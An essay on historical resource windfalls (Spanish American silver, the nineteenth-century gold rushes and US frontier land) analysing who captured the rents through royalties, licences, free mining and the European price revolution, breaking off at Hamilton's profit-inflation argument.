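# Windfall resource shocks in history and who captured the gains

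## What a windfall is and how to tell who gained

A resource windfall is a gain someone receives because a valuable resource has suddenly become more plentiful. Three of the best-known cases are the silver of Spanish America from the sixteenth century, the gold rushes of the second half of the nineteenth, and the opening of frontier farmland in the United States. Besides the people who dug the ore or ploughed the land, the claimants included governments that wanted a share, merchants who sold supplies, and people who already lived on the land. The three cases also offer a loose comparison for the abundance that artificial intelligence may bring.

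### Silver, gold and land

Spanish expeditions to the Americas looked for gold first, and the Caribbean yielded 162 tons of it between 1492 and 1520. The larger gain came from silver, mined in what are now Mexico, Peru and Bolivia, where output accelerated in the late 1540s. *The Fruits of El Dorado* (Arroyo Abad and Palma, 2020) estimates Spanish American production between 1500 and 1800 at 85,000 to 150,000 metric tons. By the 1620s Potosí, a mining city in a high Bolivian desert, had 120,000 inhabitants. According to Palma and Silva's *Spending a Windfall*, the American discoveries raised the world's stock of precious metals more than tenfold. Mexico and Peru already had large Indigenous populations when the Spanish arrived, and in the Andes the Inca emperor regularly drafted his subjects as labourers and soldiers.

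The gold rushes began on 24 January 1848, when the carpenter James Marshall found gold at John Sutter's sawmill in California. Miners had recovered an estimated 750,000 pounds there by 1855, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Rushes followed in the Australian colony of Victoria from 1851, in British Columbia in 1858, on the Witwatersrand in southern Africa from 1886 and in the Klondike, in north-western Canada, from 1897. Mountford and Tuffnell's *Seeking a Global History of Gold* puts annual world output at ten to twenty tons in the first half of the nineteenth century, 180 tons after the Californian and Victorian strikes, and 450 tons by the century's end. California's non-Indian population grew from about 14,000 in 1848 to 300,000 at the end of 1853, and Victoria's population grew from 77,000 to 411,000 in six years. About 150,000 Native people lived in California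 before the rush, according to the historian Benjamin Madley, cited in The Eagle. According to American Indian magazine's *The Dark History of California’s Gold Rush*, Spain colonised the territory from 1769, Mexico held it from 1821, and the United States seized it in 1847.

The US federal government acquired 1.8 billion acres in North America, according to *Federal Land Ownership* (Alexander and Gorte, 2007). The original states gave up their western lands to it between 1781 and 1802, and treaties and purchases added the rest, from Louisiana in 1803 to Alaska in 1867. The government then transferred much of this land to others. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could claim 160 acres free. The offer was open to "nearly any man or woman", including immigrants and formerly enslaved people, according to the National Park Service's *History and Culture*. *Homesteading by the Numbers*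 (Arrington, 2007) counts about four million claims between 1863 and 1986, of which a little over half succeeded, and 270 million acres distributed, a tenth of the country. A government table, *Disposition of the Public Domain, 1781-2002*, also lists 328 million acres granted to states, 94 million to railroad corporations and 61 million to veterans. Sovereign Indigenous nations held the territory and had already made it productive, according to *Indigenous nations and the development of the US economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish). The paper uses the term "Pristine Myth" for the idea that the land was empty, which is how histories of American growth often treat it.

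### The terms

A supply shock is a sudden, largely unforeseen change in how much of a resource is available. The discovery of gold at Sutter's Mill fits this definition exactly. The opening of American land fits it less well, since the Homestead Act alone ran for 123 years. In that case, the shocks were the individual purchases, treaties and laws that opened particular tracts.

A windfall is a gain from a supply shock that exceeds what the recipient spent to obtain it. Economic rent is income from a resource beyond what is needed to bring it into use. If ore sells for more than the wages, tools, transport and ordinary return on capital that went into producing it, the surplus is rent.

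Someone can receive the rent from a resource without gaining a windfall. Suppose a prospector stakes a rich claim and sells it the next week at a price that reflects everything the buyer expects to dig out. The claim yields rent for years, but the buyer has paid for it in advance, so the windfall goes to the prospector. The key term is therefore capture, which means ending up with the rent after entry, prices, taxes and politics have adjusted, and those who hold the gold in the first summer may not have captured any of it.

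An incumbent is someone who held land, office, capital or a market position before the shock. In California that includes Native communities and the Californios, Spanish-speaking families with land grants from the Mexican period. A newcomer is someone who moves or invests to share in the windfall, so the term includes London shareholders who never see a mine as well as the diggers themselves.

A scarce complement is something that is needed to use the newly plentiful resource but whose supply cannot grow quickly. Local labour and mercury, a key raw material, were two such complements in silver mining. Arroyo Abad and Palma list shortages of both among the reasons the Spanish Crown's silver revenue swung so widely from year to year.

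### Three ways to miscount a gain

Silver and gold were money, and a gain in money can differ from a gain in goods. If somebody on an island with 1,000 coins and a fixed harvest digs up another 1,000, then once prices have doubled, the islanders together eat exactly what they ate before. The finder gains by spending early and taking a larger share of the same harvest, while anyone who had saved coins loses. An island that trades can send the coins abroad in exchange for more goods. Europe did this on a large scale, buying silk, tea and porcelain in Asia with American silver. Palma and Silva compare actual trade between Europe and Asia with trade in a hypothetical world that had neither the metals nor the new sea routes, and find that actual trade was up to twenty times larger. They judge the metals at least as important as the routes.

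The second error is to count gross gains without subtracting costs. Mountford and Tuffnell report that perhaps 100,000 people joined the Klondike rush, and that the average one had travelled more than 2,500 miles and spent a thousand dollars on transport and supplies by the time of arrival. That implies a total of roughly $100 million spent before mining began. Both this sum and the wages the diggers gave up at home have to be subtracted from the value of the gold.

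People also easily mistake wealth taken from someone else for new wealth. Suppose a valley yields its inhabitants 100 a year in crops, game and fish, and settlers drive them out and raise wheat worth 160 a year. The settlers gain 160, but the valley's output has risen by only 60. The other 100 is a transfer from the former inhabitants, who now have nothing. Sometimes nearly all of the gain is a transfer, as when existing land changes hands. The Peralta family owned 49,000 acres on the east side of San Francisco Bay and lost all but 700 of them to lawyers, taxes, squatters and speculators, according to Calisphere's *1848-1865*.

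### Why the finder need not keep the gain

Sutter hoped to keep the discovery of gold at his mill secret to protect the agricultural estate he was building, but rumours reached San Francisco within two months. He had been among the first to know, but this did him little good because he had no means of keeping other people off the gold.

The English economist David Ricardo worked out the general point for farmland in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, first published in 1817. He imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) for the same labour and capital. In a new country with plenty of the best land, nobody pays to use it, and the farmer keeps all 100 quarters. Then the population grows, and some farmers have to work the second grade. A farmer there gets 90, so he would do equally well paying ten quarters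 to use the best land, and its owner can now charge that much. When the third grade comes into use, the charge rises to twenty on the best land and ten on the second, leaving every tenant with 80. The farmer on the best land works and harvests as much as before, but twenty quarters now go to the owner because good land has become scarce relative to the people who need it. In Ricardo's words, the advantage of fertile land is "only transferred from the cultivator, or consumer, to the landlord".

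Ricardo used the word "rent" only for payments for the soil's permanent powers, not for payments for coal or stone, which the buyer carries away. Economists now use the word more broadly to include mines, and his reasoning still applies.

A supply shock can destroy rent as well as create it. If a large new tract of the best land comes within reach while population stays the same, farmers abandon the third grade of land and then the second, and the old landlords' rent shrinks to nothing. Free frontier land earns no rent at first because there is so much of it. Whoever still holds the title when population catches up collects the rent.

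Inventions raise the same problem. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece asks why innovators so often lose out to others. His main example is EMI, the British electronics and record company, where Godfrey Hounsfield's research in the late 1960s led to the CAT scanner. Teece calls the scanner the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of x-rays. EMI launched it in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years, and had left the business to later entrants by the eighth. Teece argues that an invention earns money only in combination with other things, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support. When rivals can easily copy the core idea, profit depends on the terms on which a company can get these.

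Specialised equipment and skills give their owners more leverage than general-purpose equipment, which others can also supply. In the journal version of *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, Teece lists customers, suppliers and follower firms as frequent winners. He chose his cases to illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. He also makes an exception for inventors with an ironclad patent, or a secret as well kept as the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, who can keep the gain long enough to acquire whatever else the business needs.

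Ricardo's landlord and EMI's competitors both control something that other people need and cannot quickly produce more of. Need alone is not enough, since farmers need air more than they need any particular field, yet they pay nothing for it.

### One deposit, several outcomes

If a deposit's ore sells for 1,000 and costs 400 to extract, counting wages, equipment and an ordinary return on the money invested, the rent is 600. A sole owner who pays no tax keeps all of it.

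A royalty is a payment to the state or owner, usually a fixed share of gross output. If the state charges a 20 per cent royalty, it takes 200 and the owner keeps 400. The state gets a third of the rent because the royalty is charged on output without deducting costs. That can backfire on a poorer deposit. If the same 1,000 of ore costs 900 to extract, the rent is only 100 but the royalty is still 200. The owner would lose 100 by digging, so the ore stays in the ground and the state gets nothing. A 20 per cent tax on the rent itself would raise 20 from the poor deposit and 120 from the rich one, but the state would have to know what extraction really costs. Robin Boadway and Michael Keen argue in *Rent Taxes and Royalties in Designing Fiscal Regimes for Non-Renewable Resources* that gaps in this kind of information can justify using a royalty and a rent tax together.

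Suppose the rich deposit no longer carries a royalty, but nobody can work it without a pump that only one firm makes. The ore is worthless to the owner without the pump, so the owner would pay a premium of up to 600 over the pump's ordinary cost. How much of the 600 the pump maker gets depends on bargaining, and an owner who can wait may negotiate a lower price. If a second firm learns to make pumps and competes with the first, the premium falls towards zero and the rent returns to the owner, even though the pump is as necessary as before.

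Buyers can gain as well. If other finds lower the price of ore by 40 per cent, the same output sells for 600, the owner's rent drops to 200, and buyers pay 400 less than before.

| Arrangement | Owner | State | Pump maker | Saving to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner, no tax | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Royalty of 20% of gross output | 400 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| One pump maker, no tax | 600 down to 0 | 0 | 0 up to 600 | 0 |
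| One pump maker and the royalty | 400 down to 0 | 200 | 0 up to 400 | 0 |
| Ore price falls by 40%, no tax | 200 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The geology is the same in every row. Filling in such a table for a real episode requires answering four questions.

1. Who could exclude others? The owner's 600 depends on a fence, a title or a guard. Under open access, where nobody can exclude anybody, rivals may spend much of the 600 racing one another for it.
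2. What stayed scarce? It may be the resource itself, or it may be labour, mercury, transport or a pump.
3. How fast could rivals enter? A pump maker with a ten-year lead can grow rich on a position that would be worth very little if it lasted ten weeks. The same goes for the first digger on a creek.
4. Who wrote the rules? John Stuart Mill, in *On Rent*, a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy* of 1848, traced the landowner's sole control of a natural resource to "the arrangements of society". Societies can arrange this differently, and the people who do the arranging are often claimants themselves. As the United States built up strong property rights for settlers, Carlos and colleagues show, it increasingly disregarded those of the Indigenous nations whose land the settlers were claiming.

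## How much states took: royalties, licences and free mining

A government can capture part of a mineral windfall by taking a share of the output or by charging people for permission to dig. Spain took a share of American silver, and the British colony of Victoria sold licences to gold diggers. The United States government tried a royalty on lead, gave it up, and then took nothing from California's gold.

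### The royal fifth

The Spanish Crown left the digging to private miners. Whoever discovered a vein could claim a plot of about 440 feet by 220 and follow the vein past the boundary, provided he kept working it. In exchange he owed the *quinto*, or royal fifth, a royalty of at most 20 per cent of his output. He also paid much smaller charges for testing and coining the metal, according to Arroyo Abad and Palma.

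Officials had to see the silver to collect the Crown's fifth, and Schwartz's *King Midas in the Indies* describes the procedure. A miner took his metal to a public assayer, who tested its purity, kept a fifth for the Crown and stamped the rest. An unstamped bar was therefore evidence that its owner had not paid. The miner could ship the stamped bars to Spain or take them to a colonial mint, which registered the amount.

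Mercury sales gave officials a second way to check how much silver refiners produced. In the middle of the sixteenth century Bartolomé de Medina, a merchant from Seville, introduced a method of refining silver with mercury. Workers crushed the ore, spread it over a courtyard and mixed in salt water and mercury. The mercury bonded with the silver and was then driven off by heat. Most of the mercury came from Almadén in Spain and Huancavelica in the Andes, and the Crown controlled its sale, so officials could compare what a refiner bought with the silver he declared. If ten hundredweight of mercury normally produced 1,000 marks of silver (a mark was about eight ounces) and a refiner who bought that much declared only 600, they had reason to ask about the other 400. Refiners with rich ore could still avoid this check by smelting it over charcoal, which required no mercury.

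A lot of silver still escaped the royalty. A galleon that sank between Cadiz and Gibraltar in 1555 was carrying 150,000 pesos of declared treasure, and salvagers found another 150,000 undeclared. One wreck can't establish the rate of evasion across the empire, and owners may have paid the fifth on some of the undeclared silver before loading it. But if miners had hidden half of all output from the assayers, a royalty of a fifth would have yielded only a tenth of output.

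The official rate also fell. Mexico negotiated a cut from a fifth to a tenth in 1548. Peru did not get the same cut until 1736, so its miners owed double the Mexican rate for 188 years.

### Who kept the silver

Taxes on precious metals averaged about a fifth of the Spanish empire's revenue over the colonial period. This is a share of the government's income, not of the metal. It looks large mainly because the Crown raised so little elsewhere. Arroyo Abad and Palma put Spanish public spending at roughly 2.7 per cent of GDP in the sixteenth century, while American output of precious metals was worth about 6 per cent of Spain's GDP. If revenue roughly matched spending, metal taxes came to about 0.5 per cent of GDP, or about a tenth of the value of the metal. This estimate is crude because it combines averages from different periods, but it is about what one would expect if Mexico paid a tenth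 and smugglers paid nothing.

Most of the value therefore stayed with private miners and merchants, and Arroyo Abad and Palma conclude that local elites gained more from mining than the Crown did. Whether that holds for the rent, and not just the gross value, depends on the miners' costs. If 100 pesos of silver cost 50 to produce, the royal fifth gives the Crown 20 and leaves the miner 30. If costs rise to 60, they get 20 each, and above that the Crown gets more. Under a royalty of a tenth, the miner gets more until costs reach 80. The conclusion is therefore safer for Mexico after 1548 than for Peru.

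Merchants could also take part of the miners' share by selling them expensive imports. Only six ports in the empire could trade with Spain. Between 1660 and 1800, the price of paper in Lima ranged from a little over twice to more than nine times the price in Castile. Some of that gap was the cost of crossing an ocean under armed escort, and some was presumably profit from restricted trade.

The treasuries of Mexico and Peru spent part of the Crown's share on governing and defending poorer parts of the empire. Much of what reached Spain paid for war. Schwartz cites an estimate that 20 infantry regiments and 10,000 cavalry cost at least 5.5 million ducats a year. By comparison, Philip II's vast monastery and palace, the Escorial, cost 6.2 million over 36 years.

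Silver came with the fleets in unpredictable amounts, but soldiers needed regular pay, so the Crown borrowed from bankers in Germany and northern Italy. The bankers received part of the silver as interest. Some of that interest compensated them for the risk of lending to a Crown that was prone to default, so not all of it was a windfall.

The Crown's net gain was also smaller than its receipts. Arroyo Abad and Palma find that the Crown could usually get tax money out of the Cortes, Castile's parliament, when it made the effort, and they think it plausible that it would have built a better tax system without silver. Silver let the king send troops first and then dare the Cortes to cut off their funding. They connect this habit with Spain's later decline.

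### Victoria's monthly licence

Charles La Trobe, the lieutenant-governor of Victoria, responded to the gold discoveries of 1851 by claiming every mineral in the colony for the Crown, even under private land. From 1 September each digger had to pay 30 shillings a month for a licence, whether or not he found anything, as Dianne Reilly recounts in the C. J. La Trobe Society's *La Trobeana* (2011). La Trobe needed the money for roads and police. He also hoped to slow the rush, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Eureka Stockade*. Most of Melbourne's police and many of his civil servants had left for the diggings.

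A licence spared officials from finding out how much gold each miner had. Portugal did something similar in Brazil, where for about a decade in the mid-eighteenth century it replaced its own royal fifth with a tax on the number of slaves a miner used. Officials could count slaves more easily than they could measure gold dust. The drawback of such a charge is that it does not depend on how much gold the miner finds. The table compares what a digger would have paid in a month under the licence, under a Spanish-style fifth, and under the export duty that Victoria later adopted. It assumes a gold price of 75 shillings an ounce, with 20 shillings to the pound.

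| Gold found in the month | Value | Licence | Royalty of a fifth | Export duty of 2.5 shillings an ounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Half an ounce | 37.5 | 30 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 ounces | 150 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| 10 ounces | 750 | 30 | 150 | 25 |

The digger with half an ounce loses 80 per cent of it to the licence. The digger with ten ounces loses 4 per cent.

Across the colony, the licence captured very little of the gold's value, although it provoked widespread anger. Fees for digging and for occupying land on the goldfields raised £442,049 in 1852, according to State Library Victoria's *Victoria's budget 1852*, while land sales raised more than £700,000. An estimate in the Melbourne Argus put that year's gold output at about 4.5 million ounces, worth £17 million at 75 shillings an ounce, so the fees amounted to 2.6 per cent of its value.

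The anger grew as the easy gold ran out. The number of people on the goldfields almost tripled between 1852 and 1854, and output per head fell by 70 per cent. La Trobe had earlier announced that the licence fee would double to £3 from January 1852, but had to back down.

An export duty on gold was a known alternative to the licence. The British government suggested charging one alongside the licence in 1852, but the bill failed on the grounds that nobody could police Victoria's long borders. The next year Governor La Trobe proposed replacing the licence with an export duty. The Melbourne Chamber of Commerce lobbied hard against the duty, and the Legislative Council kept the licence at a lower price (*Re-examining the license*, 2015). The new fees ranged from £1 for a month to £8 for a year.

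Few diggers had any say in this. Most could not vote or stand for the Council because they owned no land, according to the Old Treasury Building's *Gold licence*. Squatters, the graziers who held huge sheep runs on Crown land, were well represented there, and nearly all the members who spoke for them wanted the protesting diggers tried for treason. The £8 annual licence carried a vote, but few diggers bought it because it was valid in only one district and they moved constantly from field to field.

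Licence fees became harder to collect as the number of diggers grew. Sir Charles Hotham, who succeeded La Trobe as governor in 1854, explained why in a letter to London, reproduced in Victorian Collections' *Despatch No. 47*. At first, the local commissioner knew most of the diggers and could tell who had not paid. With a reported 100,000 people on the goldfields, he knew hardly any of them, so the police had to stop everyone, and the digger who had paid was "worried by constant demands for his licence". Hotham still thought the principle fair, but wished the government had used resident assessors on commission, who would have known all the diggers.

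### Eureka and the export duty

The revolt began in October 1854, when a court of inquiry at Ballarat quickly cleared a hotel keeper of killing a miner. One member of the court was a magistrate known to have taken bribes from the hotel keeper, and some of the miners burned the hotel down. Hotham sent 150 soldiers. On 30 November, a day after a mass meeting, the police carried out another licence hunt, and miners led by an Irishman, Peter Lalor, built a stockade at the Eureka diggings. Almost 300 soldiers and police stormed it early on 3 December. The assault took 15 minutes and killed at least 22 miners and five soldiers. The government tried 13 of the rebels, and juries acquitted them all.

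In March 1855 a commission of inquiry recommended replacing the licence with two charges, one of them an export duty of two shillings and sixpence an ounce. With gold at 75 shillings an ounce, the duty was 3.3 per cent of its value. That was a little more than the share the licence had taken of the colony's gold in 1852, but successful diggers would now pay nearly all of it. The commission expected the duty to raise £220,000 a year.

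The second charge was £1 a year for a document called the Miner's Right. The commission wanted no searches for people who had not paid. Instead, a digger without the document would have no legal right to his claim or his gold, and could not recover either if somebody took it. The document also gave its holder the vote. The commission expected the benefits of paying to be "so conspicuous" that diggers would pay without enforcement. *Miner's Rights* (Institute of Australian Culture, 2023) reprints the passages. The colony adopted both charges, dismissed half the goldfield police and gave the diggers seats in the Legislative Council, one of which went to Lalor.

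Hotham doubted that the duty would last. He worried about smuggling, and after the acquittals he no longer expected juries to enforce any tax that the diggers united against. But the new duty brought in £135,608, according to accounts in The Spectator of March 1856. Officials now collected at the port instead of the diggings, so they had to inspect gold shipments rather than tens of thousands of men.

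### Free mining in the United States

The United States began with similar ambitions to Spain's. A law of 1785 reserved for the government a third of all gold, silver, lead and copper mines on the land it sold. From 1824 the government leased out the lead mines around Galena, on the upper Mississippi. Miners received exclusive permits free of royalty but had to take their ore to licensed smelters, which owed the government 10 per cent (Karen Clay and Gavin Wright, in Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources*, 2012).

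This was a good design in theory, since a smelter is large, stays in one place and handles the ore of many miners. It worked reasonably well in the 1820s. In the 1830s the smelters stopped paying, and government agents helped them avoid it. Agents also sold valuable mineral land at the minimum price for farmland, almost certainly in return for bribes. Lead mining expanded between 1836 and 1840 but produced no federal revenue. A half-hearted attempt to lease the copper lands of Michigan was no more successful, and the government abandoned it in 1846.

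So when James Marshall found gold in California two years later, the government had no officials left to manage minerals on public land. On 12 February 1848, 19 days after the discovery and apparently without having heard of it, the American military commander, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican mining laws still in force and did not replace them. He meant to protect landowners, because Mexican law let outsiders claim the minerals under private land.

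From 1849 Congress considered mining licences, auctions, leases and the sale of small plots, but every proposal lapsed. The Sierra Nevada goldfields were 3,000 miles from Washington, and the government, which had already failed to collect a royalty in Illinois, had little hope of collecting one there. Later, representatives from the new western states opposed anything that might slow the spread of mining or drain money from their region. Miners meanwhile wrote their own local codes. When Congress finally passed a mining law in 1866, it opened mineral land to citizens, recognised the local rules and charged no royalty, which left the rent in private hands.

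Clay and Wright argue that free access encouraged large-scale mining, which supported mining schools, government geology and better techniques, until the United States had the world's leading mining industry. If they are right, growth made up for some of the royalties the country didn't collect. But their history doesn't show that a modest royalty would have prevented this growth, and Spanish America built an enormous silver industry while paying one.

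### Enforcement or votes

These differences may reflect what each government could see and punish. Silver was harder to hide because refining it used a great deal of mercury and left heavy bars, while a Californian with a pan could carry a month's gold in his pocket. Victoria's tax became easier to collect once the government charged it at the port. Recent gold rushes fit the pattern too. In Benin, where the state owns the gold, police sent to clear one field in the 1990s took bribes to let the digging continue. The government gave up on eviction in 1999 and tried to introduce licences, but the miners ignored them. Andrea McDowell, who collects such cases in another chapter of Cole and Ostrom's book, also describes Brazilian rushes of the 1980s in which the discoverer of a field allotted claims to the first arrivals for about 10 per cent of their earnings. As the crowd grew, the latest arrivals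 refused to pay, and soon everyone else stopped paying too.

The royalty at Galena collapsed even though its licensed smelters were about as easy to monitor as a Spanish assay office. Being able to observe output does not help a state collect royalties if its officials gain more by ignoring what they see.

Political representation explains part of what is left. McDowell's most telling case is Indonesia, where the authoritarian government used soldiers and police to drive illegal miners off private land in 1988, then kept them out with night raids and a permanent guard. Years later the miners were back, and a new, democratic government would not repeat the operation. Across the country, 68,000 people were working for themselves on mining companies' land, and officials on the island of Sulawesi admitted that they didn't want demonstrations. One company, Aurora Gold, left in 2001 with a loss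 of $42 million. The state had already shown that it could clear the land, so it was mainly its willingness that had changed, although the change of regime may also have weakened the police.

In Victoria the two explanations are hard to separate. The economist Ian McLean lists both kinds of constraint in *Might Australia Have Failed?* (2007). The governor had few police and no control over the borders, and he was dealing with the diggers just as Britain was preparing to hand the colony over to an elected government. McLean suspects that a governor would have acted differently if the same rush had come before self-government was expected and before California had set an example.

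After getting the vote, Victoria's diggers accepted a duty that took about as large a share of the gold as the licence had in 1852, whereas the western representatives in Congress blocked every charge. One likely reason is that Victoria's duty paid for local roads and police, while a federal royalty would have sent money from California to Washington.

California did tax some of its miners. In 1850 the state legislature imposed a charge of $20 a month on foreigners who mined for gold. It repealed the law the next year and in 1852 introduced a charge of $3 a month, which fell mostly on Chinese miners. Congress had found a tax on all miners impractical, but California found it practical to tax these men, who worked the same remote hills and could hide their gold just as easily but could not vote. It also helped that many of their neighbours wanted them gone. Of the 52 local mining codes from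 1850 to 1852 that Clay and Wright examined, eight restricted foreigners.

Victoria made a similar distinction. In the letter giving up the licence, Hotham also called for a fine on ships that brought in Chinese men without an equal number of women. He proposed £10 for each single man who travelled in a cabin and £2 for each of the rest.

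## The price revolution as a transfer of wealth

Taxes and import prices determined who first held American silver, and those owners then spent it, largely abroad. Chen, Palma and Ward (2021), in *Reconstruction of the Spanish money supply, 1492–1810*, estimate the outflow from Spain at slightly more than 90 per cent of American arrivals for much of the seventeenth century. Meanwhile, prices in western Europe rose from around 1520 to 1650, in what historians call the price revolution. People who never handled a Spanish coin, such as a landlord in Sussex or a mason in Antwerp, could gain or lose heavily from the rise.

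Spain had the mildest inflation of the three regions with good records, even though the silver landed there. Munro (2008), in *Money, Prices, Wages, and 'Profit Inflation' in Spain, the Southern Netherlands*, compares consumer prices in 1646–50 with those of 1501–10. They rose 8.1-fold in Brabant, the duchy around Antwerp and Brussels, 6.9-fold in southern England and 3.7-fold in Spain. Most of the gap comes from debasement, the practice of putting less silver into a coin of the same face value. English silver coins lost 35.5 per cent of their silver over the period and those of the southern Low Countries lost 48.5 per cent, while Spain did not debase its silver coins. Measured in grams of silver, prices rose about 4.4-fold in England and 4.2-fold in Brabant, close to Spain's 3.7-fold.

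### Money and goods

Economists describe the link between money and prices with the equation of exchange, MV = PY. M is the stock of money and V is its velocity, the number of times a year the average coin pays for newly produced goods. P is the average price and Y is the quantity of goods produced in a year. Both sides measure the year's spending on those goods, so the equation is true by definition.

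Suppose a town has 100 coins, each coin changes hands three times a year, and the town grows 100 sacks of grain a year. A sack then costs three coins. If the number of coins doubles and nothing else changes, the price doubles to six. With 200 coins, the price can still stay at three if people leave half the coins in a chest, which halves the velocity, or if the town grows 200 sacks.

Chen and colleagues estimate that Spain's stock of gold and silver coin grew 15.7-fold between 1492 and 1810, while velocity fell by 11 per cent and real output grew 2.8-fold. Prices therefore rose about fivefold. If output had not grown, they would have risen nearly fourteenfold. These figures cannot prove that money caused the inflation, because Chen and colleagues calculate velocity as whatever makes the equation linking money and prices balance. The equation would therefore hold even if the causes ran in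 another direction.

### Who gains when prices rise

New money reaches some people before others. Munro describes a debasement in Flanders in 1428 that shows how much the first people to spend it can gain. The duke of Burgundy's mint cut the silver in a coin by almost 12 per cent. A merchant who brought in a fixed weight of silver now left with 144 coins instead of 127, and the duke's fee on that weight rose from two coins to three. As long as shopkeepers charged the old prices, the merchant could buy 13 per cent more. The duke's yearly income from the mint rose from £815 to £3,582. Munro finds that prices in fifteenth-century Flanders nearly always rose late after a debasement, and by less than the loss of silver implied.

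American silver travelled much further, which gave the early spenders more time to buy before prices rose. *The Primary Cause of European Inflation in 1500-1700* (Melitz and Edo, 2019) tests several delays between the arrival of silver in Europe and its effect on English prices, and finds that twenty years fits best. A merchant in Seville could spend at close to the old prices. An English labourer might find that bread had gone from ten pence to eleven while his wage was still ten. A later raise would restore his wage's buying power but not make up for what he had lost in the years between. He could even face higher prices before any silver reached England, because an exporter would not sell wool at home for less than it fetched across the Channel.

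Longer contracts produce larger transfers. If prices quadruple over 130 years, they rise by only about 1.1 per cent a year, which is low by modern standards. The table shows what happens to a landlord who sets a rent of 10 and never changes it.

| Years since the rent was fixed | Price level | What the rent of 10 buys, in starting prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 1.08 | 9.3 |
| 21 | 1.25 | 8.0 |
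| 65 | 2.00 | 5.0 |
| 130 | 4.00 | 2.5 |

The landlord's family loses three quarters of the rent, and whoever holds the tenancy gains it. If the land produces as much as before, no new wealth has been created. In this case, the length of the contract matters much more than the inflation rate. A landlord who can reset the rent every seven years never loses more than about 7 per cent, but many English landlords could not do this. Their tenants held land by custom at fixed rents, and the landlord's main chance to charge more was the fee a new tenant paid on arrival, perhaps after 21 years or a lifetime.

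Inflation also transfers wealth from lenders to borrowers. If money loses a tenth of its value over ten years, someone who borrows 100 and repays 100 returns only 90 in the old prices. A lender who expects the inflation can charge more interest, but buyers of perpetual annuities could not do so after the sale. They paid a government a lump sum for a fixed yearly income and could get their capital back only by finding another buyer. Munro's *Hamilton and the Price Revolution* reports that the Spanish Crown's annuities, mostly held by foreigners, grew from 3.6 million ducats in 1516 to 80 million in 1598. To the extent that Spanish prices kept rising, the Crown's payments to these holders bought less each decade.

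Employers gain from workers in the same way if wages rise more slowly than the prices of what the workers make. Whether wages did lag behind prices is a long-running dispute, and the answer depends partly on what was driving prices up.

### What silver caused

In 1566 a French royal councillor, Jean de Malestroit, blamed rising prices on debasement. The philosopher Jean Bodin replied two years later that the main cause was silver from Spanish America, and Adam Smith later took much the same view. The American economic historian Earl Hamilton published the first reliable yearly figures in 1934, after he and his wife had spent 30,750 hours collecting and processing them.

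Hamilton's figures also showed an awkward gap between the start of inflation and the arrival of large amounts of silver. Prices started rising in 1516–20, but Spain imported virtually no American silver in the 1520s and about five tonnes a year in the early 1530s. Miners began working Potosí in 1545 and Zacatecas, in Mexico, in 1546. Imports then climbed from 19 tonnes a year in the late 1540s to 274 tonnes in the early 1590s, seventy years after the inflation began.

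Munro fills the gap with other sources of money. From the 1460s, miners in central Europe used new pumps to drain deep shafts, and smelters used lead to separate silver from copper. Silver output from the main mines rose from 13 tonnes a year in the early 1470s to 56 tonnes in the late 1530s, a level that American imports did not pass until the early 1560s. Merchants had long sent most of this silver to Venice, and Venetians spent it in the eastern Mediterranean. Ottoman conquests disrupted that trade, and Munro thinks much of the silver went to Antwerp instead. He has no figures for the silver, so he uses copper from the same mines as a guide. Between the early 1490s and the early 1510s, Venice's share of the copper fell from 32 to 4 per cent and Antwerp's rose from 5 to 58 per cent.

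Credit grew as well. From 1507 Antwerp's courts protected people who had bought somebody else's claim to a debt, and by 1543 the law of the Low Countries let merchants pass such claims from hand to hand, much like cash. Munro argues that inflation was already under way when American silver, with help from debasement, began to sustain it in the 1550s. He points out that Hamilton had said something similar, naming German silver and credit among the early causes and calling American treasure the main cause only from about 1535 to 1600.

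Many historians prefer to explain the inflation by population growth. With more people to feed, farmers had to work poorer land, and grain became more expensive. This explains why grain rose relative to cloth, but not why prices rose in general. To explain that, these historians must also argue that families who had to pay more for bread drew down their cash instead of giving up other purchases, so money circulated faster. The sociologist Jack Goldstone added that towns speed up circulation too, because a farmer with a market nearby can sell and spend every week instead of holding coins for months after a single harvest sale.

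Munro objects that England was still thinly populated when prices took off. It had about 2.3 million people in the early 1520s, roughly half of even a cautious estimate for 1300, yet consumer prices had risen by 51 per cent since the late 1490s. He also cites the economist Deirdre McCloskey's point that more people produce and trade more goods, so prices should fall if money and velocity stay the same. But Goldstone and others think velocity rose. Munro's point about England's small population is harder to answer, although it concerns only the start of the inflation.

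Melitz and Edo tested the two explanations against each other, using yearly English data for 1500 to 1700. They estimated how far inflation could be explained by the growth of England's population and of Europe's silver supply about twenty years earlier. They controlled for changes in output, and then also for urban growth, government spending, years of unusually high mortality and climate. Silver and population both had clear effects throughout, but gold had none. Silver from America and Europe combined predicted inflation much better than American silver alone, as one would expect from Munro's account.

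Melitz and Edo's price index, set at 100 in 1700, rises 80.1 points from 19.9 in 1500. They then estimate that silver contributed 20.7 and population 16.3. These two figures are percentages of the price level in 1500, not index points, so they cannot be added together and compared with 80.1 to conclude that the two causes explain less than half of the rise.

Another of their estimates allows a rough check. A 1 per cent larger yearly inflow of silver is associated with prices 0.31 per cent higher, and a 1 per cent larger population with prices 0.95 per cent higher. Over the two centuries, silver inflows grew more than elevenfold and population grew 2.4-fold. By this estimate, either change alone would have slightly more than doubled prices, and the two together would have raised them nearly fivefold, which is about what happened. Series that all trend upwards tend to fit each other too well,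 so this close match is weak evidence. Still, in both calculations the two causes are about equally important.

American silver was one of several things that sustained the price revolution, though it did not start it. Melitz and Edo expect silver to have had similar effects across Europe, but they doubt the population argument for Spain, which was probably short of labour in the early sixteenth century.

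### Hamilton's argument about profits

In 1929 Hamilton proposed that this inflation had paid for the beginnings of modern industry. His argument had five steps.

1. American treasure raised prices.
2. Wages rose more slowly than prices.
3. Employers kept the difference as a windfall.
4. They invested it in larger enterprises with more equipment.
5. Industry therefore grew most where wages lagged furthest, in England, and least in Spain, where wages kept up.

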